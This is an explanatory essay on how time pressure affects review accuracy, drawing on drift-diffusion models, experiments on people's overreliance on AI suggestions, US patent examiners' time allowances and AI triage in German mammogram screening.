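In a laboratory, researchers can set how hard each item is and how long people have to judge it, which they can't do in an emergency department. The items are usually very simple, such as a cloud of dots that drifts slightly to the left or right, and people decide within seconds, so the error rates don't carry over to visa files or scans. But the experiments, and the mathematics behind them, help explain how much extra time helps on a hard item and why people may use that time badly.

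### Evidence that adds up

Much of this research uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of noisy evidence. If the person is judging which way dots on a screen are drifting, and they are drifting left, most glimpses move the total towards "left" but some move it towards "right". The person answers as soon as the total is a distance z, called the threshold, from its starting point in either direction. A more cautious person sets a higher threshold. Errors occur when noise carries the total to the threshold for the wrong answer first.

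Let A be the signal strength, which is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer, and set the amount of noise to 1. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give these formulas:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az))

mean decision time = (z / A) × tanh(Az)

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as Az grows. The decision time excludes the time spent seeing the item and pressing a key.

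For example, a person might use a threshold of 1 for both an easy item with A = 2 and a hard one with A = 0.5.

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Mean decision time | 0.48 seconds | 0.92 seconds |
| Errors | 1.8% | 26.9% |
| Errors with half the time | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| Errors with twice the time | Under 0.1% | 18.6% |

Halving the time raises the error rate by six or seven percentage points on either item. Doubling it lowers the error rate by eight points on the hard item but barely changes it on the easy one, which the person nearly always got right anyway. So when routing removes the easy cases, the time it frees could prevent more errors than it did before, provided the employer spends it on the remaining cases rather than just raising the intake.

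The overall error rate will jump after routing even if nobody's work gets worse. With these figures, the error rate is 6.8% for a mixed queue of 80 easy and 20 hard items, and 24.4% for a queue of two easy and 18 hard items. A manager who compared the two rates might conclude that the reviewers had become careless.

The model also suggests a way to tell hurrying from some kinds of tiredness. Hurrying lowers the threshold, while fading attention weakens the signal because the person takes in less from each glimpse. On the hard item, a 20% fall in either the threshold or the signal raises errors from 26.9% to 31.0%. But the lower threshold cuts decision time to 0.61 seconds, while the weaker signal raises it slightly, to 0.95. More errors at a faster pace therefore point to a lower threshold. That doesn't rule out fatigue, because tired people may also become less willing to look for long,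 as the effort-cost theories predict.

### Sixteen times as long for the same accuracy

Suppose an employer wants the same error rate on every item, say 10%. The error formula depends only on A multiplied by z, so a fixed error rate E fixes that product:

Az = ½ ln((1 − E) / E)

For E = 10%, Az is 1.10 and tanh(Az) is 0.8. The threshold must then be 1.10/A, and putting this into the formula for time gives

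mean decision time = (1.10 / A) / A × 0.8 = 0.88 / A²

The easy item takes 0.22 seconds and the hard one 3.5 seconds. The hard item's signal is a quarter as strong, so it takes sixteen times as long to stand out from the noise. This is because the signal adds up in proportion to time, while the noise partly cancels itself out and grows only with the square root of time.

In the hypothetical queue, reviewers spend six times as long on a hard case as on an easy one. If this rule held for case files, the extra time would keep accuracy equal only if the hard cases had at least 41% (1/√6) of the easy cases' signal strength. If their signal were weaker, reviewers would make more errors on the hard cases than on the easy ones, even at the original pace of 12 minutes per hard case.

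The rule also implies that better evidence saves a lot of time. Doubling the signal on the hard item cuts the time needed to hold errors to 10% from 3.5 seconds to 0.88. A reviewer might strengthen the evidence this much by phoning for a missing record, and that would be worth a fairly long wait.

The model predicts that halving the time raises a 10% error rate to about 19%, whatever the signal strength. Radiologists who read at double speed in Sokolovskaya's small experiment did worse than that, but searching a scan involves more than choosing between two answers.

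Fixing the time for each item causes more errors than limiting the average time. If everyone has to answer after exactly T seconds, the error rate is Φ(−A√T), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Giving every hard item exactly 0.92 seconds produces 31.5% errors, compared with 26.9% when people choose when to stop and average 0.92 seconds. For the easy item at 0.48 seconds, the error rates are 8.2% and 1.8%. People who control their own time stop early when the evidence is clear and spend the time saved on items where it isn't. This supports using a daily target that lets reviewers move time between cases rather than a timer on each one.

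### Cases that stay unclear

In the basic model, a person who takes enough time never makes a mistake. But Bogacz and colleagues point out that real people rarely reach perfect accuracy even with unlimited time. One extension of the model allows for this by letting the signal vary from item to item. On a few items the signal is negative, so the evidence favours the wrong answer and longer study makes the person more convinced of it.

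The error rate then cannot fall below Φ(−m/s), where m is the average signal and s is its standard deviation. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this minimum is 16%. With an average of 2 and the same standard deviation, it is practically zero. Items such as convincing forged certificates raise the minimum, and a reviewer who reads one for another ten minutes will probably still accept it.

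The basic model also assumes that every moment brings new evidence, which fits moving dots better than documents or blurred scans. For documents and scans, errors may stop falling much sooner than in the table. But a reviewer can often look for new evidence, whereas most laboratory participants have only what is on the screen.

### When guessing pays

The model doesn't determine how cautious a person should be, since that depends on what they are trying to achieve. One common goal in laboratory experiments is the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time:

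reward rate = (1 − E) / (mean decision time + D)

D is the time between decisions, including pressing a key and waiting for the next item. Suppose D is two seconds and every item is hard, with A = 0.5. Four levels of caution give the following results.

| Threshold | Error rate | Decisions per minute | Correct per minute | Wrong per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 30.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
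| 0.44 (highest reward rate) | 39% | 27.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 20.5 | 15.0 | 5.5 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 10.9 | 9.8 | 1.1 |

A person who guesses immediately gets as many answers right per minute as one who uses a threshold of 1. If only correct answers count, the best policy gets 39% of answers wrong, and it moves closer to guessing as the signal weakens. When there is no signal, half the answers will be right however long the person looks, so Bogacz and colleagues conclude that the best threshold is zero.

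The ranking of these four policies changes when wrong answers count against the score. If each wrong answer cancels out five right ones, only the slowest policy does more good than harm. For errors such as wrongly refusing asylum or missing a cancer, a penalty of five may be far too low.

A throughput target is a worse measure than the reward rate because it usually counts decisions whether or not they are right. The guesser does best on it, with 30 decisions a minute. Few reviewers would guess outright, but refusing a case early or quickly referring it to another team is tempting for the same reason: it counts as a finished case and takes less time than a difficult judgement. The temptation is strongest in a hard-case queue, where careful work on weak evidence takes the most time.

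### Do people wait too long?

People in experiments spend more time on hopeless items than would maximize their reward rate. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, had 24 people play a game in which Pacman stood at a fork and one of the two paths led to money. An arrow pointing up or down appeared every fifth of a second, and players could watch as many arrows as they liked before choosing. Each game lasted four or five minutes, and each correct choice earned about two cents. The next fork appeared three seconds after a correct choice and ten seconds after a wrong one.

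In the easy games, each arrow had a 70% chance of pointing to the money. In the difficult games the chance was 50%, so the arrows were no help. The mixed games had both kinds of fork, and players couldn't tell which kind they were facing. The researchers told the players these percentages and let them practise.

Excluding the time needed to press a key, players took 1.4 seconds on average in the easy games and 1.0 second in the difficult ones. The best policy in the difficult games was to guess at once, so they watched about five useless arrows each time. By a rough calculation, this cost them 13% of their possible earnings in those games.

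The researchers ran four variations with flashing patterns instead of arrows, and people waited for worthless evidence in all of them. In the two variations with the fastest patterns, people spent longer on the worthless items than on the useful ones. They judged how long to look much better when looking helped. In the easy games of one variation, the best rule was to answer once one side led by three flashes, which takes about six flashes on average, and people used 5.8.

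People may have understandable reasons for waiting too long, such as disliking guessing or wanting to be accurate for its own sake, and a small loss of earnings gives them little reason to change. According to Malhotra and colleagues, several earlier studies also found that people were more cautious than would maximize their reward rate, with older adults further from the best policy than younger ones.

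Practice may reduce this caution. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, found that people favoured accuracy heavily at first and much less after extensive training, when they came close to earning as much as possible. In a review queue with a target based only on the number of cases reviewed, the same learning could lead experienced reviewers to take less care than new ones, although professional standards and the fear of a serious mistake would encourage them to be careful.

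### Giving up on one item at a time

In mixed blocks, unlike blocks of equally hard items, the person has to work out how hard each item is while deciding it. In a game where half the forks have useful arrows and half have worthless ones, a player might see five arrows up and five down at one fork. The chance that these arrows are worthless has then risen from 50% to 71%, because useful arrows would produce an even split less often. After ten up and ten down, it is 85%. The player should therefore require less evidence as time passes and eventually guess.

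If every item is equally hard, a player who has seen ten evenly split arrows is in the same position as at the start. If it was worth looking then, it still is, so the threshold should stay constant. A companion paper, *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017), gives the best policy for other mixtures. The threshold should fall to zero if some items are impossible, but stay level or even rise if the mixture contains only easy and moderately hard items.

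People partly followed this pattern. In four of the five experiments with worthless items, they lowered their thresholds more steeply in mixed games than in easy ones. In a sixth experiment, the hard items were solvable, with 60% of the flashes on the correct side. Players kept a roughly constant threshold in the mixed games, which was close to the best policy. But when every item was hard, they accepted weaker evidence the longer they looked, although a constant threshold would have earned more.

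Malhotra and colleagues suggest that this mistake was fairly safe, since participants in these games lose little by lowering their threshold too fast but a lot by raising it too fast. The balance could easily be different for visa applications. If reviewers behave the same way, the applicants whose cases take longest will get decisions based on the weakest evidence, even without fatigue or a deadline.

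The companion paper also considers an option to skip an item and avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. Skipping is part of the best policy only when items differ in difficulty and the payoff for skipping is neither too high nor too low. This is relevant to when reviewers should refer cases onward. A hard-case queue probably contains some cases that a reviewer can settle with patient work and others that nobody can settle from the file. A reviewer who has made no progress after the usual 12 minutes therefore has some reason to think the case is of the second kind. Passing it to someone who can obtain new evidence or settle the rule may then be better than guessing or reading on.

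### Hurrying with an AI suggestion on the screen

Many reviewers also see what the software would have decided. In the drift-diffusion model, a person adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and a suggestion starts the total closer to one answer. Time pressure lowers the threshold, so less of the person's own evidence is needed to reach it. The suggestion then has more influence on the decision, even if the person trusts it no more than before.

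Suppose the software is right on 60% of hard items and the head start is exactly the size that accuracy justifies (0.41, when A = 0.5). With a threshold of 1, the person accepts 48% of the wrong suggestions. If the person hurries and lowers the threshold to 0.69, as in the earlier example with half the time, that share rises to 67%.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants recruited online played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some got a random mixture of the two and some got no help.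 On-screen timers created the time pressure, including one for a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed.

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This carryover also suggests that relaxing a target may not slow reviewers down straight away, though the researchers followed participants for only one session.

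In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without timers. This time, the timers significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, these people were also faster and more overreliant than those who had to answer before seeing it. Yet the three groups with AI help were about equally accurate.

One reason may be that the AI was better at the puzzles than most participants. In the first experiment, participants without its help scored 0.59 out of 1 under time pressure, and the AI scored 0.70. Accepting its answers led to some errors, but on average it was a sensible way to save time.

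Professionals judging real images also relied on AI more when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, the experts judged half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall and reduced the effect of time pressure.

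It also led them to abandon correct estimates for wrong ones about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. For example, an expert who correctly estimates 30% and then sees an AI estimate of 60% might move to 45% with plenty of time, or to 50% in a hurry. Both moves abandon a correct estimate, but the second produces a larger error. A statistical model of the estimates fits this explanation, since the AI's figure carried more weight under time pressure, though still slightly less than the expert's own first estimate.

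The experts always worked alone first, so practice or memory could account for some of the improvement with AI. This is less of a problem for the comparison between hurried and unhurried estimates, because each round included both kinds of estimate.

In earlier research, time pressure often made people rely more on automated suggestions, but not always. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao's team in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the effect of time pressure depended on the task and on the stage at which the pressure began.

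Neither experiment compared high-confidence and low-confidence AI suggestions. Swaroop and colleagues made their AI equally accurate on easy and hard puzzles, whereas routing software is presumably less reliable on the cases it passes to reviewers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software is right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and that a hurried reviewer working alone is right on 91% and 67%, as in the example with half the usual time. The software would then be more accurate than the reviewer on easy cases but less accurate on hard ones.

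| | Reviewer alone, in a hurry | Always accepting the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed queue (80 easy, 20 hard) | 86% right | 91% right |
| Hard cases only | 67% right | 60% right |

When a queue mixes easy and hard cases, a reviewer who is short of time does well to accept the software's answer. A reviewer who keeps this habit after routing leaves only the hard cases will make more errors, because the easy cases that justified it are gone. This is true only if the software does worse than a hurried reviewer on the hard cases, which an employer should check.

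Employers can reduce the influence of a weak suggestion by asking reviewers for their own answer first, but this takes time. In the first alien experiment, people under time pressure spent 56 seconds on a puzzle when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation, and 39 seconds when they saw it from the start. When the software sends a case to a reviewer because it was unsure, a quicker option is to hide its suggestion.

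## US patent examiners given less time per application

When the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) promotes a patent examiner, it usually allows that examiner fewer hours for the same kind of application. This is a rare case outside the laboratory in which an employer cuts the time for each case and changes little else. A study of more than a million applications found that examiners granted more patents after being promoted, and many of the additional patents were probably undeserved.

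### A budget in hours

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. Before granting one, an examiner searches earlier patents, articles and other publications (the prior art) to check that the invention is new and not obvious. Examiners get an average of about 20 hours per application and spend 40% to 50% of that time searching, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

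The patent office sets a base number of hours for each technology and divides it by a position factor, which rises with the examiner's grade:

hours allowed = base hours / position factor

USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) gives base hours of about 19 to 35 per application. The base is divided by a factor that rises with the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. If the base is 27 hours, a GS-7 examiner gets 38.6 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 20.

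Examiners earn two credits, called counts, for each application. The first decision letter earns 1.25 counts, and the other 0.75 comes later, mostly when the examiner allows the application or the applicant abandons it. An examiner's production is the hours earned through counts divided by the hours spent examining. A GS-14 examiner with 20 hours per application and 62 examining hours in a two-week period needs about 6.2 counts, or roughly three applications, to reach 100% production. Examiners can spend longer on one application and make up for it by spending less time on another.

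### What happens after a promotion

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman analysed about 1.16 million applications that the US patent office finished between 2002 and 2012. They matched these to staff records for about 9,000 examiners and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions.

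The table shows the hours allowed in a simple field (compound tools) and a complex one (artificial intelligence). The last column shows the change from GS-7 in the share of applications granted, after accounting for years of experience.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, AI inventions | Change in grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.6 points |
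| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +6.6 points |
| GS-13, can sign first decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +10.3 points |

Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications. Without a separate adjustment for experience, the rise from GS-7 to GS-14 is 18.6 points instead of 10.3.

Examiners also seemed to investigate less. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes a lot of time, because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by 4.6 percentage points as a share of the types of rejection examiners used, from an average of 45%. The share of prior art on granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by two points, from an average of 55%. The second result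 is weaker evidence because it covers only granted patents, and promotion changes which applications examiners grant.

### Were the additional patents valid?

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners grant more patents because they are better at recognising good inventions. They looked at 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The average success rate at both offices was 44%.

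A seven-point drop in the average implies that the additional patents were much worse than the rest. Suppose a GS-7 examiner grants 60 out of 100 applications, and half of those patents succeed at both foreign offices. After promotion to GS-14, the examiner grants 70, of which 43% succeed. About 30 patents succeed abroad in both cases, so the ten additional patents have added no foreign successes. This calculation is rough, and the data are also compatible with a drop of only three points, in which case about three of the ten would have succeeded abroad.

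Failure abroad doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, since more than half of the US patents in this group failed at one or both foreign offices anyway. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that promoted examiners had simply become better at spotting good inventions.

### Is time really the cause?

As with the radiologists, comparing fast examiners with slow ones would mix up the effect of time with differences in the examiners' care and the applications' difficulty. Examiners who stay long enough to reach GS-14 may also have been more generous all along. Following the same examiner through promotions removes lasting differences between people. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners in the same field, so a promoted examiner should not receive better inventions than before. Frakes and Wasserman checked this and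 found that promotion hardly changed how many applications came from large companies or had earlier filings abroad.

Promotion also brings experience, higher pay and perhaps more confidence, which could explain why examiners grant more applications afterward. The best evidence against this is that grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted but eventually fell if they stayed at the same grade. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14 had grant rates over five percentage points lower than when they arrived. If experience, confidence or pay made examiners more generous, grant rates should have kept rising between promotions, because all three normally grow then too. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build rejections in the time they have, until the next promotion cuts that time again.

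Supervision is a more serious alternative explanation, because examiners gain the authority to sign decisions alone at the top two steps in the table. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, though supervisors might have relaxed informally. Frakes and Wasserman add that an examiner who was slacking off would have no obvious reason to cut back mainly on obviousness rejections. I expect slacking to affect the most laborious work first, so I find this argument less convincing than the fall in grant rates within each grade. Supervision could explain that fall only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then slowly became stricter again.

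The results are least certain for the lowest grades, where most examiners are promoted within a year and the effects of time and experience are hard to separate. The study also measures the hours allowed, not the hours worked. Examiners in all six of GAO's focus groups described working unpaid or during leave to meet their targets. If they did this more after a promotion, the true effect of having less time would be larger than estimated.

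### Why hurried examiners grant

When patent examiners hurry, they seem to err mostly by granting patents they should have refused, whereas the laboratory model of speed and accuracy predicts more errors in both directions. This is because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding one is supposed to grant the patent.

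In a hypothetical group of 100 applications, 40 are unpatentable because of an earlier document that the examiner has to find. If eight hours of searching finds the document 80% of the time, the examiner wrongly grants eight patents. If the chance of finding it in each hour stays the same, four hours of searching finds it only 55% of the time, and the number of wrongly granted patents rises to 18, while the 60 patentable applications are unaffected.

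Granting also takes less work than rejecting, because an allowance needs almost no written justification, while even a weak rejection needs an explanation and invites a reply that the examiner must answer. The count system adds to this incentive, because an examiner who allows an application immediately earns both counts without waiting for the applicant to respond. A second non-final rejection earns no counts, according to Faile in *Examination Time and the Production System*.

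The available evidence suggests that hurried examiners rarely write vague rejections instead. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new research, reports that applicants were no more likely to appeal when the examiner who rejected them was short of time.

The Israeli parole boards spent less time on refusals and wrote shorter verdicts for them. In patent examination, a grant takes the least work and is also the result when the examiner finds no grounds for refusal. The default decision therefore depends on the institution, and a manager who watches only for rising refusals could miss the problem. To predict which way hurried reviewers will drift, an employer can ask which outcome takes the least work and which one results when the reviewer finds nothing either way.

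### Rushing at the end of a two-week period

Because examiners have to meet their targets every two weeks, they used to finish a disproportionate share of their work at the end of each period. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found that this bunching increased sharply when examiners started working from home. They attribute nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the backlog to procrastination. The main harm was delay, though reviews that examiners rushed at the deadline also needed later revision more often.

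In 2011 the office added bonuses tied to a daily measure of how long applications had been waiting. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024), by the same researchers, found that the bunching almost disappeared and waiting times fell, with no matching loss of accuracy. The study covers more than 7 million applications, according to NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity*, but only one reform. The office had also changed its credits and added two hours per application in 2010, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret.

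The hours examiners are allowed for each application affect how much work they can do on it. Spreading deadlines more evenly would change when they do that work without giving them more hours, so it would do little for reviewers whose targets leave too little time overall.

### More hours for complicated applications

The office left most of its time allowances unchanged from 1976 until the two-hour increase in 2010. In a 2019 review, it raised them by about 9% on average. It said the new allowances would reflect all the technologies in an application, its length, the number of claims (the statements that define what the patent would cover) and the size of the applicant's list of earlier documents.

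These features are easy to count but are an imperfect guide to difficulty. In a test that GAO describes, examiners reviewed applicants' lists of more than 100 documents. About 29% of the lists took less than an hour to review, and 41% took three to four hours. An obvious-looking invention with a short description might still require a difficult legal judgement.

After examiners got more time, the number of decisions that failed the office's legal checks fell by 27%, from 2,708 in 2020 to 1,984 in 2023. GAO notes that the office had not rigorously evaluated whether the extra time caused the drop. The totals also don't show whether the failure rate fell, because the number of decisions checked each year isn't given.

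Examiners can ask for more time on a particular application, but one told GAO that asking was "a cardinal sin" in their group. Others said that applicants rewrote their claims after the first decision, knowing that examiners get little credit for later rounds. Patent office officials replied that adding time brings diminishing returns.

With the same staff, longer reviews also mean a longer queue, which the grant rate doesn't measure. Frakes and Wasserman do not claim to know the best balance between review time and queue length. They estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would result in 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. That estimate uses the larger changes in grant rates. With the smaller changes in the table, the reduction would be roughly half as large.

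### Higher targets and AI search tools

In October 2025 the USPTO raised the production level for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100%. For an examiner who had been working at exactly 95%, this cuts the time per application by 5%. The office also raised the position factor for GS-15 examiners from 1.35 to 1.45. Together, the two changes would give a GS-15 examiner who only just met the old standard about 12% less time per application. The office also made it harder to earn extra time for repeated interviews with an applicant.

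Some of the changes could protect quality. Production and quality now each count for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%. Supervisors also briefly check every first decision by examiners who can sign alone, including any claims the examiner is ready to allow. Hurried examiners are most likely to make mistakes when allowing claims. Some examiners interviewed for *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) still expected quality to slip.

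Meanwhile, the office was expanding its use of AI. Since at least 2022, examiners have had a tool that finds similar patents, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). In October 2025 the office launched a pilot in which AI searches for prior art before examination starts and sends the applicant up to ten documents. In *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026), the acting patents commissioner said giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year.

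The office does not appear to have recalculated the hours per application when it introduced these tools. The 2019 increase in hours was for complexity, and none of the changes that USPTO listed in October 2025 adjusts hours for AI search. The office told GAO that better tools offset the lack of time, but it had not tested whether they helped examiners find better prior art. In the office's surveys, examiners said that the tools made examination longer. This is plausible, because examiners have to read the additional relevant documents that the tools find.

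A second GAO report, *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (2026), found that the backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. But the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%, and the share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6%. Examiners and others warned GAO that higher targets and less training could reduce examination quality and cause examiners to keep leaving.

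### If software took the easy applications

The AI tools help with the search, but patent examiners still decide the easy applications as well as the hard ones. However, in October 2025 the office cut the credit for one group of easier cases from 2 counts to 1.5. These applications, about 1.8% of filings, have claims that another country's patent office had already found allowable.

If software decided the easy applications, the office would need to make the opposite adjustment. For example, if 60% of applications took 12 hours and 40% took 32, the average would be 20. If the easy ones left the queue and the allowance stayed at 20 hours, examiners would have 37.5% less time than the remaining applications need. That is close to the 39% cut in hours between GS-7 and GS-13, which came with a 6.6-point rise in the grant rate. The grant rate in a hard-case queue would probably rise too, because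 examiners who ran out of time would still have to grant the patent, but the rise could be larger or smaller.

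## Mammograms sorted by AI in Germany

The calculation for patent examiners used invented hours for easy and hard applications, but reading times for mammograms have been measured. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If the tagged examinations were removed from the radiologists' lists and an hourly target stayed the same, radiologists would have about 25% less time than the remaining examinations need.

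### Tagged but still read

The study, known as PRAIM, covers 119 radiologists and the 461,818 women whose mammograms they read at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The software scores how suspicious each examination looks. It tags the least suspicious ones "normal" in the worklist before the radiologist opens them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it gives an alert if the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. Examinations in between get no tag or alert. This is close to confidence-based routing, except that radiologists still read every examination.

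Radiologists could read each examination in their usual viewer or in one that showed the AI's results. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and the software tagged 59.4% of their examinations. After adjusting for who read each examination and whether the software had tagged it, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group and recalled about the same share of women in both. The AI viewer therefore doesn't seem to have harmed screening, although the study wasn't randomised.

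### From 71 examinations an hour to 54

Most readings were shorter than the averages suggest. The median was 16 seconds for tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those with an alert. An hourly target has to leave room for the occasional very long reading, so the averages are the right figures to use here. For a mixed list, the average is

0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67 = 50.4 seconds

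or 71 examinations an hour. Without the tagged examinations it is 67 seconds, or 54 an hour. The table shows an hour of uninterrupted reading in each case.

| | Mixed list | Untagged only, target lowered | Untagged only, old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 71 | 54 | 71 |
| Untagged examinations among them | 29 | 54 | 71 |
| Seconds needed for each | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Seconds available for each | 50 | 67 | 50 |
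| Examinations that go on to a consensus conference | 9 | 12 | 16 |

Under the old target, radiologists have 25% less time for each examination than they took before. A radiologist who spent as long on each examination as before would need about five hours and 20 minutes to meet a quota that used to take four hours.

Tagged examinations make up 59% of the list but only 46% of the reading time. If a manager cut radiologists' hours by 59% to match the shorter list, the radiologists would have 50 seconds for each remaining examination, the same shortage that keeping the old target would cause.

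The example is an illustration, because Eisemann and colleagues don't describe an hourly target. But an earlier version of the European breast screening guidelines recommended reading 60 examinations an hour, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). That allows a minute for each examination, which is comfortable for the German mixed list but about 10% too little for the untagged examinations.

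It is hard to say how many more cancers radiologists would miss if their reading time were cut by 25%. In the British reading-order trial, readers sped up by about that much without clearly missing more cancers, but they set their own pace and most of the cases were easy. In the drift-diffusion model, which leaves out visual search, the same cut raises a 10% error rate to about 14%.

### A formula for other queues

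The same calculation works for any queue. Let p be the share of cases that the software removes, e the average time for those cases, and h the average time for the cases that remain. The old target allows pe + (1 − p)h for each case, while each remaining case needs h. The difference is p(h − e), and dividing it by h gives the shortfall as a share of the time needed:

shortfall = p × (1 − e/h)

For the German mammograms, this is 0.594 × (1 − 39/67), or 25%. Other values give the following shortfalls.

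| Share of cases removed | Easy cases take ¾ as long as hard ones | ½ as long | ¼ as long | 1/10 as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 54% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The shortfall is largest when software removes a large share of the cases and those cases took little time. It is zero if easy cases take as long as hard ones, and it cannot exceed the share of cases removed. To restore the original time for each remaining case, an employer has to lower the target by the same percentage as the shortfall.

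The formula still works when the software sorts some cases wrongly, because e and h are averages over the cases it removes and the cases it leaves, whatever their difficulty. In the hypothetical queue, the 80 cases the software decides include two hard ones and take 2.25 minutes on average. The cases it passes on take 11 minutes on average, so the shortfall is 64%. Mammograms are a milder example, because even an obviously normal examination has four images to look at.

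An employer could avoid recalculating the target by giving cases different weights. If an untagged examination counts as one point and a tagged one as 0.58 (39/67), a radiologist earns about 54 points an hour from either list. The target can then stay at 54 points whatever share of examinations the software removes, as long as reading times don't change.

### The consensus conference

Leaving the tagged examinations unread would reduce the later stages of the work less than the reading itself. It would remove 59% of the readings but only 25% of the consensus conferences. In the AI group, 12.4% of all examinations went to a conference, compared with 23% of those the software had not tagged (24,309 of 105,848).

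Hovda and colleagues report that radiologists in Norway spend an average of two minutes and 12 seconds on each case in consensus. This allows a rough estimate for Germany, assuming that conferences there take as long, with three radiologists at each, and that two radiologists read every examination at the speeds above. Screening 1,000 women would then take about 42 hours of radiologists' time with the mixed list, 28 for reading and 14 for conferences. Without the tagged examinations, it would take about 25 hours, 15 for reading and 10 for conferences. That would save 39% of the total time, compared with 46% of the reading time alone.

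A target that counts only readings does not account for this extra load. With the old target, each radiologist would read 16 examinations an hour that go on to a conference, up from nine, if the share sent there stayed at 23%. Radiologists in a hurry might raise that share by referring by default. Cancers would also be more than twice as common, at 15.7 per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.4.

### How reliable is the 25% figure?

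The radiologists could see the tags, and a tag may itself shorten reading. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, an experiment with breast tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography), AI support cut reading time by 11% overall and by 30% for the examinations with the lowest scores. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI assistance also saved more time on examinations without cancer (18 seconds) than on those with it (11 seconds).

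If the German tags had the same 30% effect, then without the tags, radiologists would have spent about 56 seconds on each tagged examination. An employer who set the target before introducing the software would have chosen about 60 examinations an hour. Removing the tagged examinations would then leave radiologists 10% short of that target. The 25% figure applies to a target based on the period when radiologists were reading with the tags.

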